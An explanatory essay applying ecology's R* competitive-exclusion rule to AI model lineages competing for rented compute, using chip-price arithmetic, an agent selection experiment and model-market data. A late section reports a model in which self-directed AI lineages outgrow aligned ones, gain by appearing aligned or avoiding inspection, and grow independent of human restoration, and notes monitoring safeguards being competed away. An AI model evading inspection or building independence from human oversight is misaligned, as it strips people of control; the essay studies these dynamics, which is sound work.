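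Even laboratory experiments on small organisms can give unclear results. In 2002, Jeremy Fox tested the rule on four species of protists, the broad group of single-celled organisms that includes Gause's *Paramecium*. Cadotte et al. (2006) cite that work as an example of the ambiguous results that resource competition theory can give for such communities. The protists eat several kinds of bacteria, and some also eat other protists. The total amount of bacteria left in a vessel may therefore be a poor measure of how much food remains for a particular species, and a protist can reduce a rival's numbers by eating it as well as by depleting their shared food.

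The rule has also passed some tests with land plants. *A Mechanistic Study of Plant and Microbial Controls over R* for Nitrogen* (2014) lists successful predictions from California grasslands, alpine meadows and Midwestern prairies. But field researchers often have to control conditions closely to get a clear result. In *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition for nutrients* (2007), the plots had uniform soil, dense sowing, regular water, little disturbance and few grazing animals. Only a few of the paired species coexisted there, and the paper suggests that other mechanisms help maintain the diversity of natural communities.

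Trees may not follow the rule even in theory. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, modelled trees that could divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood while competing for nutrients and light. The strategy with the lowest R* for the nutrient put the most energy into roots, but it did not win. This model result shows that a competitor that can survive on the least of one resource can still lose if doing so leaves too little energy for its other needs.

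The rule's good record therefore comes mostly from experiments designed to meet its assumptions. Before expecting the success rate from chemostats to hold for AI lineages, one would have to show that a single shared resource limits them and that a lineage already holding that resource cannot keep it from a rival that can survive on less. The established grasses may have kept light from their rivals in this way.

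## What R* would mean for an AI lineage

Applying the R* rule to AI lineages requires counterparts for the resource level, the growth curve and the loss rate in a business that rents chips and sells work. The counterparts below are an inference from the chemostat model, and no experiment has tested them. Figures without a named source are illustrative.

### How a lineage grows

Buyers pay for the work that a lineage's agents complete. The owner uses the money to rent chips for the next round of work and to cover other costs. The owner rents more chips and starts more copies if there is a surplus, and shuts some copies down if the earnings fall short.

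Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, base their model on much the same cycle. They measure a population by its compute. One "instance" is the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. Instances earn revenue and attention, which can finance more instances. In their model, an instance's yield is the number of new instances it finances in a normal cycle, which differs from the biological yield that R* ignores. The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also depend on their earnings and go bankrupt if their balance drops below zero.

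Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection would favour AI that helps people. In the basic version of their model, yield is constant, so one lineage's growth does not make compute scarcer for another. The R* rule depends on growth having that effect, which a market price for compute can produce.

### The break-even compute price

Suppose all lineages rent chips in one market and the supply is fixed for now. When their owners want more chip-hours than exist, the price rises until some owners give up. A high compute price therefore corresponds to a low resource level in the chemostat.

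The number of idle chips would be a poor measure of scarcity, even though idle chips are the closest equivalent to unconsumed nutrient, because every chip may be in use whether an hour on it costs one dollar or ten.

Three numbers describe how a lineage earns its living:

- w is the price that buyers pay for a unit of work.
- h is the number of chip-hours that a unit takes.
- e is everything else that a unit costs, such as software licences and human checking.

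(In Hanson's wage formula, h was a sum of money. Here it is a quantity of compute.)

If a chip-hour costs p, a unit of work costs e + hp. The lineage breaks even when that equals w, which happens at a compute price of

p* = (w − e) / h

For an AI lineage, R* would be the break-even compute price, the highest price per chip-hour that the lineage can pay out of its earnings without shrinking. If a unit of output sells for $2 and requires one chip-hour plus 20 cents of other costs, the lineage can pay up to $1.80 per chip-hour.

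To avoid shrinking, a lineage also has to replace the copies it retires, and e includes that cost. Duplicating the weights costs almost nothing, but fitting a new agent into a customer's systems may be expensive. If the fitting costs $500 and the agent completes 10,000 units before it is retired, this adds 5 cents to the cost of each unit. Copies that last twice as long add half as much, so longer-lasting copies raise the break-even price, just as a lower loss rate lowers R*.

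The link to R* can be made exact. Suppose that a lineage spends all its earnings on the next round of work. Each unit sold brings in w, which pays for w / (e + hp) new units. Now let R be the number of chip-hours that a dollar buys, so that R = 1/p. The growth factor per round is then

w / (e + h/R) = (w/e) R / (h/e + R)

This is the saturating growth curve of the chemostat model. Its maximum, r, is w/e, and its half-saturation constant, K, is h/e. The loss rate, m, is 1, because each round uses up everything that the owner spent on it. Putting these into the earlier formula, R* = Km / (r − m), gives

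R* = h / (w − e)

That is 1/p*. The lineage with the lowest R* is therefore the one with the highest break-even compute price.

One lineage would then exclude another by bidding up the price of chips. For example, a lineage that can pay at most $1.60 per chip-hour has the market to itself and has grown until the price is $1.60. A newcomer that can pay up to $1.80 still makes a surplus at that price, so it expands and pushes the price up. Above $1.60, the resident no longer covers its costs, and its owner starts shutting copies down. The newcomer takes over the chips and keeps growing until the price reaches $1.80.

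*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) derives a special case of this price. In its model, firms can use people, AI agents or both to solve problems of varying difficulty. Each AI agent uses one unit of compute, has no other costs and can solve a fixed share of the problems. Each solved problem is worth 1. Firms bid for compute until they make no profit, so the rent for a unit equals the share of problems that an agent solves on its own. The break-even formula gives the same rent when h is 1, e is 0 and average earnings per attempt replace w.

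The result assumes that there is more work than people and AI agents can do, and that the agents can work alone. When Ide and Talamàs restrict the agents to advising people, some compute sits idle and its rent falls to zero. Compute would then no longer be a limiting resource. Every lineage that covers its other costs could afford all the compute it wanted, so being able to pay more than the others would bring no advantage.

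### When the winner is also the cheapest

The fourth step of the argument identifies the winner as the lineage with the lowest cost per unit of work. This is correct if every lineage sells the same work at the same price, w, and pays the same price for compute. When the compute price rises to the winner's break-even level, the winner's cost per unit of work equals w. Every rival breaks even at a lower compute price, so at this level its cost per unit is higher than w.

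However, this compares costs at the compute price at the end of the contest, and the lineages may rank differently at today's price. For example, suppose lineage A needs one chip-hour and $0.20 of other costs per unit of work, while lineage B needs half a chip-hour and $1.20 of other costs. A might be a large model that works unassisted, and B a small one whose output a person has to check. The table shows how much each can pay for a chip-hour.

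| Price of a unit of work | Most that A can pay | Most that B can pay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | $1.00 | nothing | A |
| $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.60 | A |
| $2.20 | $2.00 | $2.00 | tie |
| $3.00 | $2.80 | $3.60 | B |
| $4.00 | $3.80 | $5.60 | B |

When the price of work rises by a dollar, A can pay one dollar more per chip-hour. B can pay two dollars more, because it needs only half a chip-hour to do the same work. The ranking reverses when the price reaches $2.20, even though neither lineage has changed.

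Whether A or B is cheaper also depends on the price of compute. A unit costs A $0.20 plus the price of one chip-hour, and it costs B $1.20 plus half that price. A is therefore cheaper when a chip-hour costs less than $2.00, and B is cheaper above that. The costs of A and B are made up, but a switch at $2.00 is plausible, because Hintze's estimate for renting an H200 works out at roughly $2 to $4 an hour.

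The two-microbe example had the same structure. At a work price of $3, A's maximum growth factor is 15 and B's is 2.5, but A's half-saturation constant is 5 chip-hours per dollar and B's is about 0.42, so A does better when compute is plentiful and B does better when it is scarce. Raising the price of work has the same effect as lowering the loss rate did for the microbes, since either change lets a slow grower break even.

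Here too, the lineage that leads early may not win. Suppose work sells for $3 and a chip-hour costs $1. A unit then costs A $1.20 and B $1.70. Every dollar spent on A brings back $2.50, compared with about $1.76 for B, so A expands faster. But this expansion drives up the price of compute. At $2.00 a chip-hour, the two earn the same return. At $2.80, A only breaks even, while B still gets back about $1.15 for every dollar, so B keeps growing and pushes the price towards $3.60.

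The analysis so far holds the price of work fixed, which is a strong assumption. With a fixed supply of chips, replacing A with B doubles the work the chips can do. If buyers will buy the extra work only at a lower price, w falls back towards $2.20, where neither lineage can displace the other and both may stay in business.

If buyers pay some lineages more than others, the cheapest lineage can lose outright. Suppose that when a chip-hour costs $1.80, a unit of work costs A $2.00 to produce and B $2.10. Buyers pay $2.00 for A's unit but $2.20 for B's, perhaps because they trust work that a person has checked. A can then pay at most $1.80 for a chip-hour, but B can pay up to $2.00, so B outbids A and wins.

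Unequal compute prices can have a similar effect. If both lineages sell work at $2.00 but A's supplier charges 30 cents above the market price, A starts to shrink once the market price passes $1.50, while B doesn't shrink until it passes $1.60. A well-mixed chemostat has no such differences.

### Cost per token and cost per unit of work

Companies commonly price access to their models by the token, but ranking lineages by cost per token can mislead because some tokens take more energy to process than others. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use, includes the analyst Simon Couch's estimates of 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million new input tokens, and 39 per million tokens that the system has already processed and stored. By these estimates, an output token uses fifty times as much energy as a stored one.

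The amount of work in a "task" varies even more. Bahi gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer and 150 for one task delegated to a coding agent, about 440 times as much. The 150 figure comes from a single source, with a range of 60 to 290. A lineage that answers questions and one that completes programming projects cannot be ranked by energy per request.

The more important problem is that agents fail, and somebody has to pay for the failures. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured what this does to costs. Their agents repaired, adjusted and built computer simulations of power converters, the circuits that change electricity from one form to another. The models ran on a small NVIDIA device, and a separate script checked every result without relying on the agent's own report. If a run succeeds with probability s, then

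cost per solved task = cost of a passing run + ((1 − s)/s) × cost of a failing run

At a success rate of s, a lineage averages (1 − s)/s failed runs for each success. If one run in ten succeeds, the cost of each solved task includes an average of nine failed runs.

Building a simulation from a written specification was especially hard. Flash-Next, a model with openly available weights, passed only 1 of 48 such runs with a limit of 115,000 tokens per run. In 26 of the 48, it used up its tokens before writing anything and returned the empty template it had started with. The passing run took about 163 kilojoules and a failing run about 167, so the formula gives roughly 8,000 kilojoules for one solved task. The measured total was 8,357 kilojoules.

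Li and colleagues then doubled the limit to 230,000 tokens. Flash-Next passed 32 of 62 runs, and a different, larger model running on two linked devices passed 9 of 10. Energy per solved task fell by a factor of eight to fourteen across these two set-ups. For Flash-Next, output tokens per solved task fell from 5.4 million to 0.4 million, even though each run could use twice as many.

The model that used the least energy per run did not use the least per solved task. On repair tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 8.6 kilojoules in a typical run but passed only 8 of 111, so it used 215 kilojoules per solved task. Flash-Next passed 73 percent of its repair runs and used about 96 kilojoules per solved task. This comparison of the two models is rough, because energy per repair also varied about fourfold with circuit size.

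A model with a high price per token can likewise have a low cost per task. On construction tasks, the cloud model gpt-6.1-sol needed about 29,000 output tokens per solved task. Flash-Next needed nearly fourteen times as many, even with the larger limit. Output per solved task would therefore cost the same on both models if the cloud model's price per output token were almost fourteen times Flash-Next's.

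Using more compute on each run did not always help. Making one model reason longer about a tuning task lowered its success rate and raised the energy per solved task fivefold. Showing Flash-Next how many tokens it had left cut the energy per solved task by about 40 percent on two construction tasks, mostly because it stopped before running out. Li and colleagues conclude that costs depend on the whole configuration, including the tools, the token limit and the checks, and not on the model alone. If so, two owners can run the same model and have different break-even compute prices. Under the R* rule, their copies would count as competing lineages, since all copies in a lineage must have the same costs.

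In the break-even formula, the success rate s changes h. If every attempt takes k chip-hours, whether or not it succeeds, then h = k/s. An agent that spends half a chip-hour per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time needs about 0.63 chip-hours per unit of work. One that spends a tenth of a chip-hour per attempt but succeeds 5 percent of the time needs 2 chip-hours, more than three times as much, even though each attempt uses a fifth of the compute.

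This calculation assumes somebody notices the failures. In the converter study, people had to write and calibrate a checking script for every new type of task. Li and colleagues rank labour as the largest cost and electricity as the smallest, at least at the scale of one small device. That labour belongs in e, so a lineage whose mistakes are hard to spot may have high costs even if it uses very little compute, which would put it in B's position. The study's exact ratios may not carry over to large data centres, since most local runs used one model on one type of device and the energy figures cover only its graphics processor.

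### When a less advanced AI survives

Ide and Talamàs come closest to publishing the exclusion argument when they explain why their main model contains only one AI. They argue that firms can rent compute on demand and switch it from one AI system to another, so competition between AI providers directs compute to the best-performing system. In an extension with several AI technologies, they show that only the most advanced is used if all of them need similar amounts of compute.

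If two agents use the same amount of compute and have no other costs, the one that solves more problems earns more per unit of compute and can outbid the other. This agrees with the R* rule, because the more advanced AI also has the lower cost per solved problem.

People do not exclude one another in this way. In the model, workers with very different levels of knowledge all find jobs, although they all use the same resource, time. An expert cannot use a novice's hours to do expert work, but an AI model can run on chips taken from a rival.

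The result changes when a less advanced AI needs substantially less compute. Ide and Talamàs find that it may then coexist with the more advanced one, and they cite small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku as examples. If each agent worked alone, the break-even formula would still give a single winner. An AI that solves 90 percent of problems with one unit of compute can pay 0.90 per unit, while one that solves 60 percent with half a unit can pay 1.20 per unit, so the less advanced AI would displace the more advanced one.

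A small AI and a large one can both survive if they work together. Firms in the model can have workers who try each problem first and a more knowledgeable "solver" who helps when they fail. Suppose a small AI solves 50 percent of problems using 0.6 units of compute per problem, and a large one solves 90 percent using 1 unit. Alone, the small AI can pay about 0.83 per unit of compute and the large one 0.90. If the small AI tries every problem and passes the unsolved half to the large one, which spends 0.1 units on each, they solve 90 percent of the problems using an average of 0.65 units per problem. Together they can pay about 1.38 per unit, so a firm has a reason to keep both.

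Here each AI makes the other's compute more productive. The chemostat model rules this out because its populations affect one another only by using up the resource. The fourth step would then require comparing the costs of whole teams, and a surviving team could contain more than one lineage.

### Training as a fixed cost

Ide and Talamàs use "compute" to mean only the running of an already trained AI. They quote Aravind Srinivas, founder of the AI company Perplexity, who asks how developers recover the cost of a large training run when buyers leave as soon as a better, cheaper model is available. The break-even compute price also leaves out the cost of training.

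Hanson's wage formula divides the cost of training by the number of copies. Here it is more useful to divide it by the units of work sold. If training costs F, and the lineage sells Q units before it needs a new model, training adds F/Q to the cost of each unit. The highest compute price at which the lineage can also pay for its training is

(w − e − F/Q) / h

Once a model exists, its owner has already spent the training money, so the owner gains by running copies as long as compute costs less than (w − e)/h. The lower break-even price, which includes training, matters when the owner has to pay for a successor out of earnings.

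Suppose a unit of work sells for $2 and A and B each cost $100 million to train. If each sells a billion units, training adds 10 cents to the cost of a unit, so A can pay $1.70 for a chip-hour and B can pay $1.40. But if A sells only 100 million units, training adds $1 per unit and A can pay only 80 cents. A large B would therefore beat a small A, even though A can pay more for compute before training costs are counted. A would have to sell 250 million units to match B.

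Each microbe must build its own body out of the resource, whereas all the copies in an AI lineage share a single training cost. In the basic chemostat model, a head start affects only how long exclusion takes, but if AI lineages must pay for new models out of their earnings, it can decide which one survives. Investors could offset this advantage by paying to train a small lineage's next model before its sales can cover the cost.

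Strong competition also leaves little money for training. If the compute price rises to A's limit of $1.80, A covers its running costs and has nothing left to train a successor. An owner who controls every copy of A could stop expanding earlier, when a chip-hour costs slightly more than $1.60. B still could not survive, and A would keep almost 20 cents per unit. At that margin, a little over 500 million units would pay for another $100 million model.

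This restraint works only if nobody else can run A. If its weights were public, many independent firms could run copies, and each would gain by adding more until the price of compute reached $1.80.

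## Does the lowest cost decide? A selection experiment and market data

The fourth step of the argument is that the lineage with the lowest cost per unit of work survives. This follows if buyers pay only for finished work and pay every lineage the same price. But real buyers often pay by the token, cannot always tell a good answer from a bad one, and pay some companies several times as much as others.

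### Selecting agents for cheap answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds each. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the token condition, it paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. In the accuracy condition, it instead paid 500 units for each wrong answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. The agents and the rewriting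 model were not given the payment rules, and the agents had no memory or feedback.

A neutral condition showed the effect of rewriting without selection. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts from any agent in the population. They ran each condition ten times and traced every agent back to one of the 20 founders of its run.

| | Tokens charged | Errors fined | No selection |
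|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 10% | 37% to 94% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 309 to 160 | 312 to 443 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 1.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the leading lineage | 93% | 47% | 32% |

Charging for tokens halved token use, and accuracy collapsed. Surviving prompts in that condition included "You are a silent calculator", while the fined populations ended up with instructions to work step by step and double-check. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more also got more answers right (correlation 0.82), so selection against long answers also removed the agents that did the arithmetic properly. A bias in the rewriting does not explain the collapse, because accuracy rose slightly without selection, though the rise was not statistically significant.

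Dividing average tokens by average accuracy gives a rough estimate of the tokens used per correct answer. This figure rose from about 840 to 1,600 under the token charge and fell to about 470 in the fined populations. The agents that won under the token charge used the fewest tokens per submission but the most per correct answer. The researchers paid for submissions, so the result agrees with the fourth step only if a unit of work is whatever the buyer will pay for. A buyer who wants correct sums but cannot check them would get agents that use about 1,600 tokens per correct answer.

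In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. That resembles competitive exclusion, but the agents did not deplete anything. An agent that wrote 90 tokens made a profit of 10 units whether the others wrote 50 tokens or 500. No rival could raise the price it paid, and it could go bankrupt only through its own losses.

This may also help explain why five lineages survived where the researchers fined errors. With a payment of 100 and a fine of 500, an agent breaks even if it is right 80 percent of the time. By the last round, the average agent was right 94 percent of the time and earned about 70 units a round. Better agents could not push out a solvent one. If they had all been bidding for the same chips, the accuracy needed to break even would have risen.

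The numbers of surviving lineages are also hard to compare because turnover differed. The token charge removed almost three times as many agents as the fines did, so founding lineages had more chances to disappear. Even in the last round, the average agent under the token charge wrote 160 tokens and so lost 60 units. The neutral condition is a fairer comparison because its turnover was almost the same as under the token charge. Chance alone reduced 20 lineages to 6.7 in the neutral condition. Selection accounts for most of the further drop to 1.3 under the token charge, helped by the rule that only the five most profitable survivors could pass on their prompts.

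Researchers could test the R* rule itself by giving a population a fixed supply of tokens, letting the price rise until demand matched the supply, and paying only for correct answers. They could measure each lineage's break-even price in isolation and predict the winner before mixing the lineages, as biologists do with microbes.

### Cheap models and their share of the market

Outside the laboratory, companies choose among hundreds of models and can see the price of each. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies these choices using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It measures each model's capability with an index that combines eight benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming.

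Anyone can download the weights of an open model and sell access to it, while the creator of a closed model controls who may run it. At the same index score, open models cost 87 percent less than closed ones, after adjusting for differences such as a model's age and how much text it can take in. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the later journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts the gap at about 90 percent.

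Buyers still sent most of their work to closed models. The working paper's introduction describes the open models' share of OpenRouter tokens as consistently below 30 percent, but its detailed results show the share rising from about 25 percent in January 2025 to about 45 percent in August, then falling back to about 25 percent in December. The decline came as buyers took up Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's cheap closed model for programming.

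Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to price. Their preferred elasticity is −1.11, so a 1 percent higher price goes with about 1.11 percent fewer tokens bought. At that elasticity, a seller that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens and takes in about 1 percent more money.

This estimate compares companies that sell the same open model, so it does not measure how readily buyers switch between models, which is what competition between lineages depends on. It is still informative, because with identical weights a small discount should attract nearly all buyers if they cared only about price. The companies also differ in speed, reliability and how they treat customers' data, and those differences appear to be enough to keep the more expensive ones in business. Some of the measured response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which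 takes price into account when a customer lets it choose the seller.

A price cut in 2026 shows competition between models more directly. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers OpenAI's discount on two of its models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. For most of that time, Terra's price was 60 percent lower and Luna's 90 percent lower. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, so customers spent more than twice as much on Terra and about 40 percent more on Luna. About three-quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models.

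Terra and Luna's growth seems to have come from the discount rather than from their being new. Both were less than three weeks old when the discount began, but so was Sol, a third model that OpenAI launched on the same day as them. Sol stayed at full price, and its use rose by only 11 percent. Price moves buyers between lineages, but Terra and Luna together still reached only 7.8 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 0.7 percent.

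In late 2025, Google's models were the most used in just over half of the 12 categories of work that Demirer and colleagues examined, and other companies led in the rest. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Use was more concentrated within most categories than in the market as a whole, and translation was the most concentrated. This is roughly what we would expect if models displace one another within a type of work but not across types.

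The clearest displacement in the data happened within one company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. The leading models from other companies hardly lost any use.

Evidence on whether firms need several models is mixed. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But at most of those firms, a single model accounted for more than 90 percent of use, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. The largest users may differ. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, based on a service that passes companies' requests to AI models, high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average.

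### More tokens, less money

Buyers no longer leave cheap open models largely unused. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from 11 percent in April to 36 percent in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). It was 56 percent by August, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

Their share of spending is much smaller, at 8.6 percent in July and 14 percent in August. Vercel found that Anthropic received 65 percent of July's spending for 30 percent of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other companies combined. In programming, the Chinese company DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. The shares of spending are estimates because Vercel values every request at the published list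 price, and its customers are not a sample of all AI users.

The R* rule concerns the size of a lineage, which in the chip-rental model is the number of chips it uses. Shares of tokens and spending don't measure this exactly. A small model can produce many tokens on few chips, so its share of tokens exaggerates its size. Shares of spending are inexact because a company's revenue includes money it keeps as profit or spends on training.

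This also means that a large gap in price may not reflect an equally large gap in cost. Many companies can sell the same open model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed model's owner doesn't face this competition and can charge more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* compares prices, but the fourth step is about costs. Anthropic's models could be much closer to DeepSeek's in running cost than in price.

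Other things being equal, a lineage that earns more per unit of work can bid more for chips. Anthropic's large share of spending is therefore compatible with the break-even formula, though it is evidence against the claim that the lineage with the lowest price wins.

The market may also be changing too fast for competition between models to reach an outcome. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of use, yet none had been on the market in February. On Vercel's service, 81 percent of the tokens in July 2026 came from models that had not been available there six months earlier. If a model survives alongside a cheaper rival for a few months, that does not show it could do so indefinitely.

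Some recent figures suggest that price is becoming more important. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (journal version, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*) argues that firms used falling prices in 2025 to move to more capable models, so the average price they paid per token stayed fairly stable. In 2026 that average fell. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Cheaper Chinese open models have also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

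### Why buyers pay more at the same score

Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations for the popularity of closed models. The index may not capture important differences in what the models can do, or buyers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, privacy concerns or less customer support. These explanations have opposite implications for the fourth step.

If the index misses part of the work, cost could still decide which model wins. Suppose a company wants a program repaired, and each failed attempt uses $20 of an engineer's time. An open model charges 50 cents per attempt and succeeds 70 percent of the time, while a closed model charges $5 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Counting retries and the engineer's time, a finished repair costs about $9.30 with the open model and $6.30 with the closed one, so the closed model is about a third cheaper per unit of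 work even though it charges ten times as much per attempt. Two models with the same average on eight benchmarks could easily differ this much on one company's programs.

But buyers might choose the closed model even if both succeeded equally often, because they trust the brand or never tried the alternative. The lineage with the lowest cost per finished repair could then lose, and the fourth step would fail. Privacy and support are harder to classify. If a hospital cannot legally send its records to a certain company, that company's model does not meet the hospital's standard for the work, however well it answers questions.

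Vercel favours the explanation based on the work itself, arguing that buyers first decide what a task requires and then choose by price among the models that can do it. Customers can switch models on its service by changing one line of code. Three-quarters of the larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July, so inertia is unlikely to explain Anthropic's position. When Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a three-week suspension under export controls, its daily use soon reached the earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never done so before, so habit is unlikely to be the reason, though the model's reputation may still have influenced them.

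Better records could distinguish between the explanations. They would need to cover a large set of real tasks and include the cost of each attempt, whether the result passed the buyer's own checks, the number of retries, and the time people spent on checking and repairs. If buyers choose the model with the lowest total cost per accepted result, the fourth step holds, and the price gap only shows that tokens are a poor unit. If they keep choosing models with a higher total cost, something other than the cost of the work determines their choice.

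A company could also assign tasks to models at random and hide the models' names from the people judging the results. Random assignment would keep the harder tasks from going mostly to the expensive models, and hiding the names would show how much of the preference depends on reputation. Prices per finished task would also help buyers compare lineages, since finished tasks are what they want to buy.

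### Costs that buyers do not reward

If the cheapest lineage does win, any cost that buyers will not pay for puts a lineage at a disadvantage. Safeguards are an important example. A lineage might run a second model to watch for dangerous actions, refuse some profitable requests or pay people to investigate strange behaviour. Much of the benefit of these safeguards may go to people who are not its customers.

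Lineage A from the earlier example can pay up to $1.80 for a chip-hour when a unit of work sells for $2. If monitoring increases its compute use by 10 percent, it can pay only about $1.64. An otherwise identical rival without the monitoring would displace it. Under the R* rule, even a safeguard that costs a tenth of a cent would eventually have the same result, though much more slowly.

The safeguard survives if customers pay enough extra for it, or if lacking it leads to fines and lost business that cost more than the safeguard does. A legal requirement that applies to everyone also removes the disadvantage of having it. The requirement can still change which lineage wins, because the same cost per unit lowers the break-even price most for lineages that use little compute. A quality that isn't rewarded can disappear quickly. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy had no value to an agent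 under the token charge, and it was almost gone within 25 rounds, although nobody had selected against it directly.

Lo and Zhao examine whether behaviour that helps people can survive this kind of pressure. In their model, an "aligned" instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, and a "self-directed" instance spends everything on its own replication. If the service only makes people richer or more numerous, and they support every AI lineage equally, self-directed lineages get the same benefit without spending resources on the service, so an aligned lineage needs some advantage that its rivals do not share.

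That advantage can come from the way a lineage fails. Its instances share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once, and people do much of the work to restore them. If people preferentially restore instances that have helped them, aligned behaviour slows the lineage in ordinary times but protects it after a disaster. That protection can outweigh the slower growth because growth compounds over many generations, and one very bad period can cancel several good ones.

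A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. In four periods out of five, each self-directed instance leaves three instances and each aligned one leaves two. In the fifth period a shared failure occurs, after which people restore 90 percent of the aligned instances and 10 percent of the self-directed ones. Over the five periods, an entirely self-directed lineage multiplies by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.1, or 8.1, and an entirely aligned one by 14.4. A half-aligned lineage grows the most, by a factor of 19.5, because it multiplies by 2.5 in each good period and still keeps half its instances after the failure.

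The result depends on people telling aligned instances from self-directed ones. If they restored 70 percent of the aligned instances and 30 percent of the self-directed ones, the self-directed lineage would multiply by 24.3, and no mixture would do better. Lo and Zhao prove that when restoration is the only help humans give, selection favours no aligned behaviour below a minimum accuracy, even if the lineages cannot recover without people.

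Lineages must also continue to need that help. Suppose people restore only aligned instances, but every lineage can revive 40 percent of its instances by itself. If 90 percent of the aligned instances come back in total, the self-directed lineage multiplies by 32.4 and again beats every mixture. In the full model, too, aligned behaviour disappears once the lineages' own ability to recover is large enough relative to human capacity, even if people identify aligned behaviour perfectly. A lineage can reach that point by investing in its own recovery. If AI systems can keep growing in number without people, that growth can also eliminate aligned behaviour without any new technology, because limited human help has to cover more instances.

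People also need a reason to keep checking how AI systems behave, because checking takes effort and those who do not check may benefit just as much as those who do. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among humans favours those who leave the checking to others. Some private benefit for those who check can sustain checking, but only if enough people already check to make aligned behaviour worthwhile for the AI lineages. Otherwise, aligned behaviour declines as checking declines, which gives people even less reason to check.

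Lo and Zhao also consider penalties for systems that people judge to be self-directed. The penalties must be strong enough to make self-directed behaviour unprofitable, but if they are too strong and the judgements are unreliable, a lineage may gain more by appearing aligned or avoiding inspection than by helping people. Aligned behaviour that depends on restrictions erodes after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

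Even if some aligned behaviour survives, there may be too little of it to stop the human population from declining as AI grows more abundant. People have some protection when AI lineages cannot recover without them. A shrinking human population then restores fewer of them, later failures reduce their numbers, and the harm they do falls before it can drive humans to extinction. These results come from a model in which people choose whom to restore. The nearest equivalent in today's market is a customer or government deciding whether an AI model may return after a failure, and the sales data do not show how much that decision depends on the AI model's past conduct.

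## Is compute, energy or capital the single limiting resource?

The second step of the argument is that one resource limits every lineage. AI agents need chips, memory, electricity, buildings, cooling water and money, but not every necessary input is limiting. An input limits lineages only if more of it would let them grow and if their growth makes it scarcer.

If data centres can buy all the cooling water they want at a fixed tariff, a lineage that needs less water has slightly lower costs per chip-hour. But no lineage can drive out the others by using more water, because its use doesn't change the price they pay. Water becomes limiting if a drought forces the utility to ration it, because every litre that goes to one data centre is then unavailable to the others.

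Prices give a rough way to tell the two cases apart. Where suppliers can easily produce more, competition keeps the price close to the cost of production, even if growing lineages buy a lot. If the price climbs as lineages grow and stays well above the cost of production, suppliers probably cannot keep up with demand. A high price alone is weak evidence of this, because some things are expensive to make.

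### Liebig's law of the minimum

In the 1840s the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the idea that a crop's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to what the plants need. Extra nitrogen does not help a field that is short of phosphorus. This idea, known as Liebig's law of the minimum, applies to essential resources, which cannot replace one another.

Chips and electricity are essential to AI agents in this sense. If each copy of an agent has a chip to itself, then

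copies = the smaller of (number of chips) and (connected power / power per chip)

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts of capacity with about 24,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At one copy per chip, an owner with 10,000 of these chips but only 16 megawatts of power can run 8,000 copies. Buying more chips would not raise that number, but another 2 megawatts would add 1,000 copies. Once the owner has 20 megawatts, chips become the limit.

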